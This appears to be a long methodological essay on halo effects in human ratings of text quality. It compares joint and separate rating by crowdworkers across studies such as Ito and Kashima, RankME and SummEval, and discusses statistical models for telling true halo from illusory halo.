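### Correlations within and between raters

Researchers can make much the same comparison without separate tasks if several workers have rated each text on both qualities at once. They correlate one worker's style scores with the same worker's organisation scores, and then with another worker's organisation scores. A worker's private impression of a text affects only the first correlation. In the example, the first correlation is .61 and the second is .28. Correcting the second for disagreement between workers again gives .50. The same correction would raise the first to 1.1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the two scores must share an error.

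Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies that reported correlations between criteria of job performance, and compared correlations within one rater's scores with those between different raters' scores. Halo inflated the correlations within one rater's scores by 33% when supervisors gave the ratings and by 63% when colleagues did. At those rates, a true correlation of .60 would appear as .80 in supervisors' ratings and .98 in colleagues' ratings.

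Halo explained only part of the correlations, however. After the researchers allowed for halo and three other kinds of error, a single general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance. Some employees really seemed to be better at most parts of their jobs, so treating every high correlation as a rating error would have discarded a good deal of real information.

This method treats disagreement between raters as error, which isn't always justified. *Disentangling the meaning of multisource performance rating source and dimension factors* points out that differences between groups of raters may reflect real differences in how they perceive performance. For example, a supervisor and a colleague see an employee in different situations. Crowdworkers read the same text, but a chef and a tourist could still disagree about whether a restaurant review is easy to read, and both could be right.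 If the chef finds the review both readable and coherent because the technical terms are familiar, the method will wrongly count this as halo.

Averaging the scores before calculating the correlations would hide most private impressions. With ten workers per text, the averages in the worked example would correlate at .52 in joint rating and .46 in separate rating, so two different procedures would look nearly alike. This matters for the conversation study, which correlated scores after combining them for each conversation. A strong correlation between such averages suggests either a shared impression or criteria that truly go together, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

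### Comparison with experts

A researcher can also compare crowdworkers with experts. Balzer and Sulsky proposed this comparison for ratings in general in a review of halo research, and Eckes and Jin (2022) summarise the reasoning in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*. If experts are largely free of halo, their scores show the true correlations between criteria, and any higher correlations in other raters' scores suggest illusory halo. But experts are expensive, many projects have none, and their ratings may also contain some halo.

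Differences in accuracy also confuse the comparison. In the worked example, experts with no impression variance and an error variance of 0.2 would produce a correlation of .42. Crowdworkers with an impression variance of 0.6 and an error variance of 1.4 would produce .37. The crowdworkers would appear to have less halo, even though the experts have none. The comparison is more informative when researchers know how reliable both groups are and when both groups rate in the same way. Kim's teachers and novices did not rate in the same way.

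Researchers who alter texts don't need experts to estimate what changed, but their experiments don't show how strongly the qualities correlate in ordinary texts.

### What remains after a Rasch model

Some raters are generous with everyone, which raises correlations when a researcher pools scores from many people. A many-facet Rasch model is a statistical model that allows for this. It describes the log-odds of a score, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the score one step lower:

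log-odds = text quality − criterion difficulty − step difficulty − rater severity

A criterion is difficult if texts tend to get low scores on it. Step difficulty reflects how hard it is for a text to move from one score to the next, such as from 3 to 4.

The model gives an expected score for each text, criterion and rater. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score. If a rater scores a text higher than expected on both style and organisation, the rater may have a favourable impression of that text. The correlation between residuals on different criteria is called residual halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, calculates it by dividing each residual by its expected spread and averaging the correlations over all pairs of criteria.

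Residual halo can reflect real similarities between criteria as well as rater bias, because the model gives each text a single overall level of quality. If style and readability share something that coherence lacks, their residuals will correlate even when the rater is unbiased. Residual halo also depends heavily on which other raters are in the model. Sunkavalli found values between .00 and .26 for trained human raters when the model included only humans, and between .36 and .59 for the same raters when it also included language models that had scored the same essays.

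This is likely because the model estimates each essay's quality from the scores. With only two raters, much of one rater's impression is included in that estimate, so subtracting the estimate removes it from the residuals. With eleven language models added, one person's impression barely affects the estimate, so more of it stays in the residuals. Sunkavalli concludes that comparisons of residual halo can't be interpreted when the studies use different raters or scoring guides.

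Researchers have also looked for halo in fit statistics, which measure whether a rater's scores are more or less predictable than the model implies. These statistics are also hard to interpret. Eckes and Jin explain that halo makes scores look too predictable when the criteria are about equally difficult, but too unpredictable when the difficulties vary a lot.

### The mixture model

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, tried to identify the individual raters who show halo. Their model assumes that there are two kinds of rater, and estimates how likely each person is to be of either kind:

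- normal rater: log-odds = text quality − difficulty of this criterion − step difficulty for this criterion − rater severity
- halo rater: log-odds = text quality − one common difficulty − one common step difficulty − rater severity

Halo raters treat all criteria as equally difficult. If most people give lower scores for organisation than for style, someone who scores the two equally across many reviews probably isn't separating them. But if the criteria are in fact equally difficult, normal raters will also give them similar scores, and the model attributes the similarity to true halo.

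Eckes and Jin report that the model classified more than 99% of raters correctly in simulations. It needs enough texts per rater and was more accurate with more criteria. Jin and Chiu also applied it to three real data sets and found illusory halo among experienced raters. But the simulations can only show that the method works when raters behave as the model assumes.

Real halo may not look like that. A worker might add a point to every criterion for reviews he likes and subtract a point for reviews he dislikes, but always score organisation lower than style. His general impression contaminates his scores, but the model is unlikely to classify him as a halo rater because he keeps the usual difference in difficulty between the criteria. Conversely, it might flag a careful worker who disagrees that organisation is harder than style. The model therefore probably detects inadequate discrimination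 between criteria better than it detects a general impression that raises or lowers every score equally.

Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of essays from TestDaF, a German language exam for international students who want to study in Germany. All the raters were trained specialists and used a four-point scale.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 307 | 206 |
| Raters | 18 | 12 |
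| Criteria | 3 | 9 |
| Raters flagged with reasonable certainty | 0 | 3 |
| Average change in an essay's rank | 1.29 places | 0.83 places |

In the first set, one rater had an estimated 74% chance of being a halo rater, but the estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the second set, five raters had estimates above 50%, and three of these were between 95% and 100% with little uncertainty. For these essays, the mixture model and an ordinary Rasch model gave nearly the same ranking, as the last row of the table shows.

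The mixture model also didn't fit the scores any better than the ordinary one, which weakens the evidence that the three flagged raters showed halo. Eckes and Jin say the model might also have missed some halo because most raters had scored only about 30 essays and many of the criteria were similar in difficulty. So the small number of flagged raters is weak evidence that the others were free of halo.

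### The case for a moratorium

Murphy and colleagues called for a moratorium in 1993 because a halo index mixes true with illusory halo, and because even illusory halo has unclear consequences. A company that trained its managers and saw the correlations fall would not know whether the ratings had improved.

Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, reported that different halo measures were not strongly related to each other and were not related to measures of accuracy. They thought halo might be more useful for studying how raters think than for judging the quality of their ratings.

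Murphy and colleagues wrote that separating true from illusory halo was impossible in most field settings. Eckes and Jin reply that this is "no longer valid in its generality" because the mixture model can do it with ordinary ratings. That seems too optimistic, because the model separates the two kinds of halo only if halo raters treat the criteria as equally difficult, and Eckes and Jin's own results don't show that it describes real raters better than a model without halo.

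Murphy and colleagues' objection is strong when researchers treat a single correlation as halo, as in the studies of recommendation software and AI platforms. It is much weaker against a randomised comparison of joint and separate rating, because both groups read the same texts, so true halo can't explain a difference between them. Solomonson and Lance's finding also helps, because if halo error is unrelated to true halo, researchers can study the error without first working out the true correlations.

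A lower correlation between criteria doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate. In the worked example, separate rating lowers the correlation but makes each worker's comparisons between criteria less accurate. To show that separate rating gives better scores, researchers need an independent standard of quality, such as carefully checked expert scores or texts with known faults.

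## What happened when crowdworkers rated coherence, organisation, style and readability together?

Ito and Kashima made the most direct comparison of joint and separate rating by crowdworkers. They had people score the same texts both ways to get data for testing statistical corrections for halo effects. In joint rating, a worker's scores for one text varied less across criteria, and this held for both kinds of text they used. It is hard to say how much of the change was a halo effect, because the two conditions differed in more than the number of questions per task.

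### Design and results

Workers from Lancers, a Japanese freelancing platform, rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on five-point scales for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Ito and Kashima shuffled the criteria so that none always came first.

Each text received up to 100 ratings on each criterion, from 549 workers for the reviews and 589 for the profiles. The reviews alone required up to 25,000 scores in each condition, which take 5,000 joint tasks or 25,000 separate ones. Most projects collect far fewer ratings per text. With 100 ratings, the random error in a text's average score is about 0.1 points.

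| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, joint | Profiles, separate | Profiles, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across-criteria variance | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Variance across texts | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |

The average scores hardly moved, so a researcher who compared only averages would have found almost nothing. But the across-criteria variance fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. In more familiar units, two of a worker's scores for the same review typically differed by about 1.04 points in separate rating and 0.82 points in joint rating. (These are root-mean-square differences, which equal the square root of twice the variance.)

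The variance in scores on one criterion from text to text also fell, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. Workers chose the middle grades more often when they rated the criteria together.

This second change makes the first harder to interpret, because joint raters may just have been more cautious and used less of the scale. If every score moves towards the middle by the same proportion, both variances fall by the same percentage. For reviews, a 21% fall would have taken the across-criteria variance from 0.538 to 0.423, more than half of the way to the observed 0.338. For profiles, an 11% fall would have taken it from 0.558 to 0.497, about two fifths of the way to the observed 0.404. Caution could therefore explain a large part of the fall in across-criteria variance, but not all of it.

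Caution and halo are also hard to tell apart here, because both can make extreme scores rarer. If a review deserves 5 for style and 2 for organisation, a worker who lets each quality influence the other might give it 4 and 3, which are both closer to the middle of the scale.

### Approximate correlations

Ito and Kashima don't report correlations between criteria, so the estimates below are calculated from their published variances. The average correlation is approximately 1 minus the variance across criteria divided by the variance across texts. For separately rated reviews, this is 1 − 0.538/0.947, or .43.

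| | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | .43 | .55 |
| Profiles | .45 | .55 |

So joint rating raised the average correlation by about .10 or .11. Greater caution alone would not produce this rise.

The estimates depend on several assumptions, including that the criteria have equal averages, which is unlikely to be exactly true. If differences between the averages contributed 0.05 to the across-criteria variance, removing that contribution would raise the estimates for reviews to .48 in separate rating and .61 in joint rating. The averages hardly changed between conditions, so the correction would be about the same size in both, and unequal averages can't explain why the estimates are higher in joint rating.

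The estimates also assume that both variances describe comparable workers. In the separate condition, the across-criteria variance comes only from workers who rated a text on more than one criterion (169 for reviews and 178 for profiles). If their scores varied more from text to text than other workers' scores did, the estimates for separate rating are too low. But only a large difference would remove the effect. The correlations would be the same in both conditions only if these workers' variance across texts were about 1.18 instead of 0.947 for reviews, and about 1.25 instead of 1.019 for profiles.

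The calculation also assumes that Ito and Kashima divided by the number of scores minus one when calculating each across-criteria variance. If they divided by the number of scores instead, the published variances are too small for the formula. With five scores per text in both conditions, the correlation would then rise from .29 to .43 for reviews and from .32 to .44 for profiles. The rise would be larger if many workers in the separate condition had scored only two or three criteria, because dividing by the number of scores shrinks the variance most when scores are few. The sizes of the correlations are therefore uncertain, but the correlation rises under either formula.

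The overall criterion probably affects the correlation levels too. Five criteria make ten pairs, and four of them include overall quality, which should correlate with the other criteria even if raters are perfectly careful. If those four pairs correlate at .60 and the average over all ten is .55, the other six average about .52.

### Halo or extra noise?

Careless errors in separate rating could also explain the gap between the correlations. The covariance between criteria helps distinguish these errors from halo. Under the same assumptions as before, the average covariance is the variance across texts minus the across-criteria variance. For reviews, it was 0.409 in separate rating and 0.406 in joint rating, but for profiles it rose from 0.461 to 0.503.

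There are at least three ways in which joint rating could reduce the across-criteria variance, and each has a different effect on the covariance:

- **Shared impression.** The same impression of the text enters all five scores in joint rating only. The variance across texts stays the same, so the covariance rises by the full amount that the across-criteria variance falls.
- **Levelling.** The worker judges each criterion, then moves every score part of the way towards the average of the five. That average doesn't change. Its variance equals the covariance plus a fifth of the across-criteria variance, so the covariance has to rise by a fifth of the amount that the across-criteria variance falls.
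- **Extra error in separate rating.** There is no halo effect, but workers make more random errors when they score one criterion at a time. These errors are unrelated to each other, so the covariance is the same in both conditions.

| Change in covariance from separate to joint | Reviews | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a shared impression | +0.200 | +0.154 |
| Expected from levelling | +0.040 | +0.031 |
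| Expected from extra error in separate rating | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated from the published variances | −0.003 | +0.042 |

The results for the reviews look like extra error, and those for the profiles look like levelling. A shared impression alone doesn't fit either set, but it would if workers also used less of the scale when they rated the criteria together.

This is weak evidence against a halo effect in the reviews. The predictions of levelling and extra error differ by only 0.04, and sampling error could easily be that large. The result also depends on which variance formula Ito and Kashima used. If they divided by the number of scores, and workers had scored all five criteria, the covariance rose by about 0.05 for reviews and 0.08 for profiles, which in both cases is at least as much as levelling predicts.

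Extra error is still a serious alternative explanation, because a small amount would be enough. The separate ratings of reviews would need an additional error variance of about 0.20, which a worker would produce by scoring one point too high in 10% of ratings and one point too low in another 10%. People who answer a single question about the same kind of text over and over might well make such slips.

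Releasing the separate tasks on different days may have added noise too, because a worker's standards can change from one day to the next. Scores for different criteria can then differ for reasons unrelated to the text. In joint rating, a worker gives all five scores within the same few minutes.

*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) shows how large such changes are on average, using several hundred thousand labels that judges had given to web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The judges used five grades, which the researchers converted to a 0–100 scale. Average scores differed by up to about two points depending on the day of the week. They were almost two points above the general average at 2pm, and much lower between 2am and 6am.

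A two-point difference between days is 0.08 of a step on a five-point scale. Two scores that differ by 0.08 have a variance of 0.0032, far less than the fall of 0.200, so judges being generally more generous on some days than others can't explain the result. However, these averages cover hundreds of judges, and one person's opinion of one text could change much more. Thomas and colleagues also expect larger effects in less-trained workers than in their judges, who had passed a test, faced regular checks and earned an hourly wage.

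Ito and Kashima's data could probably settle the question. The data include up to 100 ratings per text, so researchers could measure quite precisely how well workers agree on a single criterion in each condition, and how much more strongly criteria correlate within one worker's scores than between different workers' scores.

### The order of the conditions

The paper gives contradictory accounts of which tasks came first. This matters because many workers did both kinds of task, 137 of them for reviews and 262 for profiles.

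If the joint tasks came first, some workers may have carried over their impressions, or even their scores, to the separate tasks. The true effect would then be larger than the measured effect.

If the joint tasks came last, some workers were more practised by then, and perhaps more bored. Thomas and colleagues found that as a session went on, judges spent less time on each label, and the difference between consecutive scores shrank by 0.016 points per label on a 100-point scale. A worker who scored all 50 reviews jointly would give 250 scores, so at that rate the difference would shrink by 4 points by the end, or 0.16 of a step on a five-point scale. That loss of variation would be noticeable, although workers doing many separate tasks in one session would get tired too.

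The order of questions can affect workers' answers even when the questions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 US workers through Prolific and randomly assigned them to label tweets in one of five ways. In two of the groups, workers judged up to 50 tweets for either offensive language or hate speech, then went through the same tweets again for the other. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Workers may have given fewer positive answers to the second question because they were tired, or because they had just judged the same tweets on another question. The latter would be a carry-over between separate tasks of the kind that Ito and Kashima tried to prevent.

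### Selection, pay and significance tests

The 169 people who scored reviews separately on several criteria had chosen to do more tasks, while a worker could be counted in the joint figures after a single task. If those who returned were better at telling criteria apart, separate rating would show a higher across-criteria variance even if the procedure made no difference. Comparing joint and separate scores from the same people would remove much of this problem, at least for those who had scored several criteria separately.

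Joint raters also earned half as much per score, which might have encouraged them to hurry, but they had less to read per score. If reading a review takes 30 seconds and answering a question takes 5, a five-cent joint task takes 55 seconds and pays about 5.5 cents a minute, while a two-cent separate task takes 35 seconds and pays about 3.4 cents a minute. Joint rating could therefore have paid better. The more important difference may be that joint raters could save time by answering all five questions with one judgment, whereas separate raters had only one question to answer.

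The paper's significance tests treat thousands of ratings as independent, although many came from the same workers. A worker who rarely distinguishes between criteria will show that habit in every text they rate. If each worker contributed 30 ratings, and ratings from the same worker correlated at .10, then 5,000 ratings would contain only as much information as about 1,280 independent ones. The tests therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

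The main result would probably survive a test that counts each worker as a single observation. Suppose workers' average across-criteria variances have a standard deviation of 0.5, about as large as the averages themselves. With 169 workers in the separate condition and at least 137 in the joint one, the fall of 0.200 for reviews is about 3.5 times its standard error. For profiles, the fall of 0.154 is about 3.2 times its standard error. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this calculation doesn't rule out selection or the order of the conditions.

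The best-supported finding is that Ito and Kashima's joint rating procedure made each worker's scores more alike, and not only because workers used a narrower range of the scale. A rise of about .10 in the average correlation is a reasonable estimate of the difference between their joint and separate procedures. This figure could overstate the halo effect if separate rating added noise or attracted more careful workers, or understate it because separate ratings may contain some halo too.

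### Other experiments with crowdworkers

Two earlier experiments assigned crowdworkers to joint or split questions at random, but neither provides the correlations needed to confirm Ito and Kashima's result.

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) is the closer of the two in subject. In the study, 77 workers rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence, which meant relevance to the conversation. They rated both criteria either on one screen or on two screens in a row, and could type any number as a rating. Some also saw an anchor, a standard reply with a value of 100 on both criteria.

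Without an anchor, average ratings were similar, at 58.9 with one screen and 61.3 with two. Agreement between workers changed much more. The table shows this agreement as intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, no anchor | .74 | .76 |
| Two screens, no anchor | .87 | .15 |
| One screen, anchor | .92 | .86 |
| Two screens, anchor | .84 | .73 |

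Agreement on coherence almost disappeared when workers without an anchor rated it on its own screen. A halo effect could explain this. Workers had a clear definition of readability, which mentioned fluency, grammar and repeated words, and they agreed fairly well about it. If they based their coherence ratings on readability when the two questions appeared together, they would also have agreed about coherence, even if they judged it no better.

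Random error is another possibility. Agreement was lower with two screens in three of the four comparisons, which would happen if splitting the questions made workers less careful. The groups had only 18 to 22 people each, so a few unusual workers could have strongly affected the figure of .15. Using two screens also separates the ratings only weakly, because workers still rated both criteria in the same session. Santhanam and colleagues published their data but didn't report how strongly readability and coherence correlated in each layout.

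Kern and colleagues had a much larger sample, and their tests account for each worker labelling many tweets. Workers who saw both questions on one screen marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. The four groups with split questions marked 54.4% to 59.0% as offensive and 28.2% to 33.5% as hate speech. So combining the questions changed the answers, and self-selection cannot be the reason because workers in this study were randomly assigned to groups.

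But this isn't clear evidence of halo either. The one-screen group ticked whichever labels applied, while the other groups had to answer each question. Leaving a box unticked is easier than answering "no", which could explain why the one-screen group used both labels less. The labels also record whether a tweet belongs to a category, not how good it is. Kern and colleagues published the full set of labels, so other researchers could check whether individual workers in the one-screen group gave a tweet both labels more often than expected from that group's lower totals.

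No replication of Ito and Kashima's comparison seems to have appeared since 2024, and their paper doesn't link to the ratings. More recent studies of crowdworkers mostly report correlations from a single procedure. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, the final labels for logical and stylistic coherence correlated at .34, and their correlations with the other five qualities ranged from .18 to .37. These figures are Kendall's τ, which compares how two criteria rank the same items and is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. Crowdworkers' labels for different qualities can therefore remain distinct. But the study had no condition in which workers rated each quality separately, so we can't tell how much halo the labels contain, especially since workers agreed so little (.19 on average) that random error must have lowered the correlations.

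Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested more indirectly whether halo had contaminated the human scores in their data. They divided the texts into two groups, according to whether a text's score on a criterion was close to its standing on the other criteria or further away. They reasoned that halo would affect some annotators more than others, so annotators should disagree more about texts whose qualities diverge. Agreement was similar in the two groups, and they concluded that halo was unlikely to have strongly affected the human scores.

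The test can miss a halo effect that most annotators share. It also sorts the texts by scores that the halo effect may have changed. If a review has excellent style and poor organisation, but its style leads every annotator to give it 4 for both, the review would go into the group of texts with similar qualities, and the annotators would appear to agree perfectly.

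## Does separate rating also lower the correlation for machine-generated text?

Separate rating can lower the correlation, but not for every pair of criteria. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had crowdworkers rate restaurant descriptions written by software, either on three criteria at once or on one criterion per task. With separate rating, the correlation between naturalness and overall quality fell almost to zero, but the correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose. The fall can't be attributed to halo alone, because the workers who rated naturalness separately were also shown less information.

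### Fluency and adequacy in machine translation

Translation researchers had the same problem a decade earlier. They usually scored each machine-translated sentence on two five-point scales, one for fluency and one for adequacy (how much of the original meaning the translation keeps). Two scales seem necessary because a translation can be clumsy but complete, or smooth but wrong.

In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) used both scales, fluency and adequacy, in a competition between translation systems. More than 100 judges, mostly volunteers and researchers who had entered the competition, scored both criteria on the same screen. The systems' rankings by average fluency and by average adequacy correlated at .88 to 1.00 for translations into English and .71 to .96 for translations out of English. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded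 that people find it hard to separate the two criteria, and that the distinction "might be false".

The correlations only weakly support that conclusion. Each compares the averages of only five to eight systems, and a better system may well produce translations that are both more fluent and more accurate. The judges also ranked whole translations from best to worst on separate screens, without scoring fluency or adequacy. For translations into English, the system rankings from that task correlated with the fluency rankings at .89 on average, only slightly below the .93 between fluency and adequacy. So most of the correlation doesn't depend on giving two scores at the same time.

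The low agreement between judges was a better reason to change the method. Two judges gave a sentence the same fluency score 40% of the time and the same adequacy score 38% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random scoring. These rates correspond to kappas of .25 and .23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking whole translations gave a kappa of .37 and took 20 seconds per sentence instead of 26.

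Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore recommended replacing the two scales with ranking. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) write in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* that by 2021 the competition was asking judges for a single overall quality score. They think the high correlation between fluency and adequacy justifies this, and cite a figure of .69 from a 2015 study.

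### Restaurant descriptions

Novikova and colleagues wanted to keep the criteria and get more distinct scores for them. They worked on software that turns a list of facts into a sentence or two. The list might give a restaurant's name, its price range and its customer rating, and the software has to express all of this in normal English. They used three criteria:

- informativeness: whether the text gives all the useful information in the list
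- naturalness: whether a native speaker could have written it
- quality: how good the text is overall, taking grammar, fluency, adequacy and other important factors into account

Quality is the overall criterion here, so it should correlate with the other two.

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study by much the same team, used joint rating only. Three crowdworkers scored each of 2,460 texts on six-point scales, and the correlation between naturalness and quality was .81. In 2017 the researchers attributed this to the criteria themselves (true halo), since both concern the wording of the text, and their definition of quality at the time mentioned only grammar and fluency. In 2018 they cited the same result as an example of judges failing to distinguish between criteria (illusory halo).

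The agreement between workers suggests that there was some of each. The intraclass correlation was .45 over the whole study. If that is the reliability of one worker's scores, the combined scores of three workers have a reliability of about .71. Even if naturalness and quality were the same thing, two independent sets of scores with that reliability would correlate at only about .71. The observed .81 is higher, so each worker's two scores probably shared some error. This argument is rough because the .45 covers all three criteria, and the reliability of naturalness and quality may have been higher.

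Jointly rated scores can still contain separate information, even with a correlation of .81. On texts about hotels, one system clearly beat another on naturalness (4.99 to 4.62), while the two systems' quality scores were practically equal (4.54 and 4.53).

### The comparison in *RankME*

The 2018 study used 100 texts from each of three systems, and three crowdworkers rated each text. In the joint condition, workers saw the list of facts and rated all three criteria in one task. In the separate condition, each criterion had its own task, and workers who rated naturalness didn't see the list.

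The researchers repeated the comparison with three scoring methods. The first was a six-point Likert scale. The second was magnitude estimation, which some of Santhanam and colleagues' workers also used. Workers compare each text with a reference text that has a fixed value. If the reference is worth 100, a text that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50. The scale has no upper limit, and workers can express small differences. The third method, which the researchers call RankME, adds a ranking. Workers see the texts that different systems generated from the same list of facts, and score them relative to each other as well as to the reference.

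The correlations between criteria were as follows. They are Spearman correlations, which use the order of the scores instead of their size.

| Criteria | Method | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Likert | .54 | −.01 |
| | Magnitude estimation | .44 | −.03 |
| | RankME | .28 | −.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Likert | .00 | .54 |
| | Magnitude estimation | .48 | .71 |
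| | RankME | .55 | .74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Likert | .15 | −.18 |
| | Magnitude estimation | .03 | −.07 |
| | RankME | .09 | −.08 |

Naturalness and quality were less correlated when rated separately, but informativeness and quality were more correlated under all three methods. Novikova and colleagues conclude more broadly that separate rating can minimise the correlation between criteria.

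The average of the three correlations fell by .10 or .11 with each method. Ito and Kashima's published variances imply a fall of about the same size, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the average here combines a large fall with a large rise, both for reasons particular to this experiment.

### Agreement between workers

Separate rating also changed how well the workers agreed with each other. These are intraclass correlations:

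| Criterion | Method | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Likert | .07 | .12 |
| | Magnitude estimation | −.03 | .27 |
| | RankME | .11 | .42 |
| Quality | Likert | .02 | .41 |
| | Magnitude estimation | .22 | .60 |
| | RankME | .10 | .68 |
| Informativeness | Likert | .93 | .78 |
| | Magnitude estimation | .59 | .79 |
| | RankME | .72 | .82 |

Agreement rose in eight of the nine comparisons, which is evidence that carelessness in separate tasks doesn't explain Ito and Kashima's result. The largest gains were for quality. Hiding the list of facts can't explain those gains, because the list was on the screen in both conditions. Santhanam and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but with small groups of workers who rated both criteria in one session.

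The low agreement in the joint condition is also the study's best evidence that workers added correlation of their own. With Likert scales, reliability was .07 for naturalness and .02 for quality. If the errors in the two scores were independent, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about .04, the square root of .07 × .02. The observed correlation was .54. If the researchers averaged the three workers' scores first, the limit would still be only about .10. Nearly all of the .54 must therefore come from something that a worker's two scores shared with each other but not with other workers' scores.

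That could be the worker's impression of the particular text, which is a halo effect in the usual sense, or some workers' tendency to rate everything generously. Novikova and colleagues published their data, so if the files identify the workers, other researchers could subtract each worker's average score and see how much of the correlation remains.

### Why the fall overstates the halo effect

It is hard to believe that the true correlation between naturalness and quality is about zero, as separate rating suggests. The definition of quality includes grammar and fluency, and a text that no native speaker would write should lose points for both. Separate rating therefore probably changed something besides the halo effect.

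The hidden list of facts is the most likely reason for such a low correlation. Suppose a system receives six facts about a pub and writes one smooth sentence that mentions two of them. A worker who rates naturalness sees only the sentence and will probably give it a high score. A worker who rates quality also sees the list and will mark the sentence down for leaving out four facts. Their scores would differ even if neither worker was prone to halo effects, because they had different information.

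Workers who rated quality separately seem to have looked mainly at missing or wrong facts. With RankME, the reliabilities of informativeness and quality were .82 and .68, so independent scores should correlate at about .75 at most, and the observed correlation was .74. The correlations for the other two methods were also close to their limits (.54 against .57 with Likert scales, and .71 against .69 with magnitude estimation). If the published correlations use averages of three workers, the limits are higher and the true correlations are about .7 to .8, which is still strong. The researchers think that informativeness and quality stayed close because workers saw the list in both tasks.

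This also explains most of the fall for naturalness. If quality scores mostly reflect completeness, and naturalness has little to do with completeness in these texts, then naturalness and quality can't correlate much. The study could have tested this explanation by having another group rate naturalness separately with the list on the screen. Comparing that group with the joint group would have shown the effect of separating the questions, and comparing it with the other separate group would have shown the effect of hiding the list.

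Unreliable scores make the Likert result hard to interpret. With reliabilities of .12 and .41 in the separate condition, a true correlation of .50 between naturalness and quality would appear as about .11, not far from the observed −.01. The RankME result is more informative because its reliabilities were higher, at .42 and .68. A true correlation of .50 would appear there as about .27, but the researchers found −.04. Naturalness judged without the facts therefore seems almost unrelated to quality judged with them.

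The same reasoning applies to the correlation that rose. In the joint Likert condition, quality had a reliability of only .02, and scores that are almost pure noise can't correlate much with informativeness unless the two sets of scores share errors. When workers rated quality separately, its reliability rose to .41 and the correlation rose from .00 to .54. With RankME, the joint correlation of .55 was about twice the maximum that the reliabilities allow if errors are independent (.27), so it probably contained some halo. The correlation still rose when the tasks were separated, because the scores became much more reliable. A correlation can therefore rise even when the halo effect gets weaker, and researchers who judge separate rating by the correlation alone would conclude that it had failed.

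The texts probably also varied little in naturalness. The three systems used similar methods, and even in the separate condition neither magnitude estimation nor RankME showed a clear difference in naturalness between them. If nearly all the texts sound about equally natural, workers will disagree about the order and the correlations will be low, however the form is laid out. The results might differ for texts that range from fluent to barely readable.

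### The E2E challenge

The three systems came from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition in which 17 institutions built software to write restaurant descriptions. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) used the separate design to judge 20 entries and a baseline. Crowdworkers ranked five texts at a time for either quality or naturalness, and again saw the list of facts only when they rated quality. The organisers said they wanted to minimise the correlation between the two criteria. They left out informativeness because the human-written training texts didn't always mention every fact either.

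The entry Sheff2 came first for naturalness and last for quality. Chen came third for naturalness and second to last for quality. Both produced short texts, averaging about 16 or 17 words when most systems averaged more than 22. Workers found that 62% of the texts from each left out information, compared with 17% for Slug, the overall winner.

Based on the published rankings, the correlation between naturalness and quality is about .18 across all 21 systems. It rises to about .56 without Sheff2 and Chen, which wrote smoothly but left out facts, so the two criteria were fairly closely related for most systems. This supports the idea that missing information, and not just the removal of a halo effect, lowered the correlation in the earlier experiment.

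The challenge had no joint condition, so we can't tell whether joint rating would have hidden Sheff2's good writing. It might have, because a worker who has just noticed that half the facts are missing may also rate the writing lower. But separate rating clearly didn't stop workers from giving related scores to related qualities, which is what we would want if part of the correlation is true halo.

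### Correlations in other datasets

Most datasets of rated machine-written text have several criteria but only one rating procedure. Sai and colleagues calculated the correlations between criteria in datasets for six kinds of text, including summaries, image captions and chatbot conversations. Most of the correlations (Kendall's τ) were below .5. They don't report which datasets used joint rating, but the translation data came from Callison-Burch and colleagues, whose judges scored both criteria together.

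The highest correlation was .76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was. Those two qualities are close in meaning, and many people would have trouble explaining the difference. Ratings of whether the chatbot repeated itself, asked questions or made sense correlated weakly with most other criteria. For image captions, correctness and thoroughness correlated at .41. This pattern fits true halo and inadequate discrimination about equally well.

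Sai and colleagues argue that when the correlations are this low, one overall score isn't enough to evaluate a text. That seems right as practical advice, though random error could be masking some halo effect.

The comparison between experts and crowdworkers is more useful. SummEval, a dataset released by Alexander Fabbri and colleagues in 2020, has scores from both groups for 1,600 machine-written summaries. Sai and colleagues found that the crowdworkers' scores correlated much more strongly across criteria than the experts' scores. Both groups rated the same summaries, so true halo can't explain the difference. Independent random errors can't easily explain it either, because they lower correlations, so the experts would have to have made more of them than the crowdworkers.

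This is probably the best evidence in these datasets that crowdworkers add correlation to their scores, but it doesn't show that joint rating is the cause. The crowdworkers may have had a vaguer idea of what each criterion meant, and that confusion would persist in separate tasks. Some may have given every criterion the same score to finish quickly, which would be harder to do in separate tasks.

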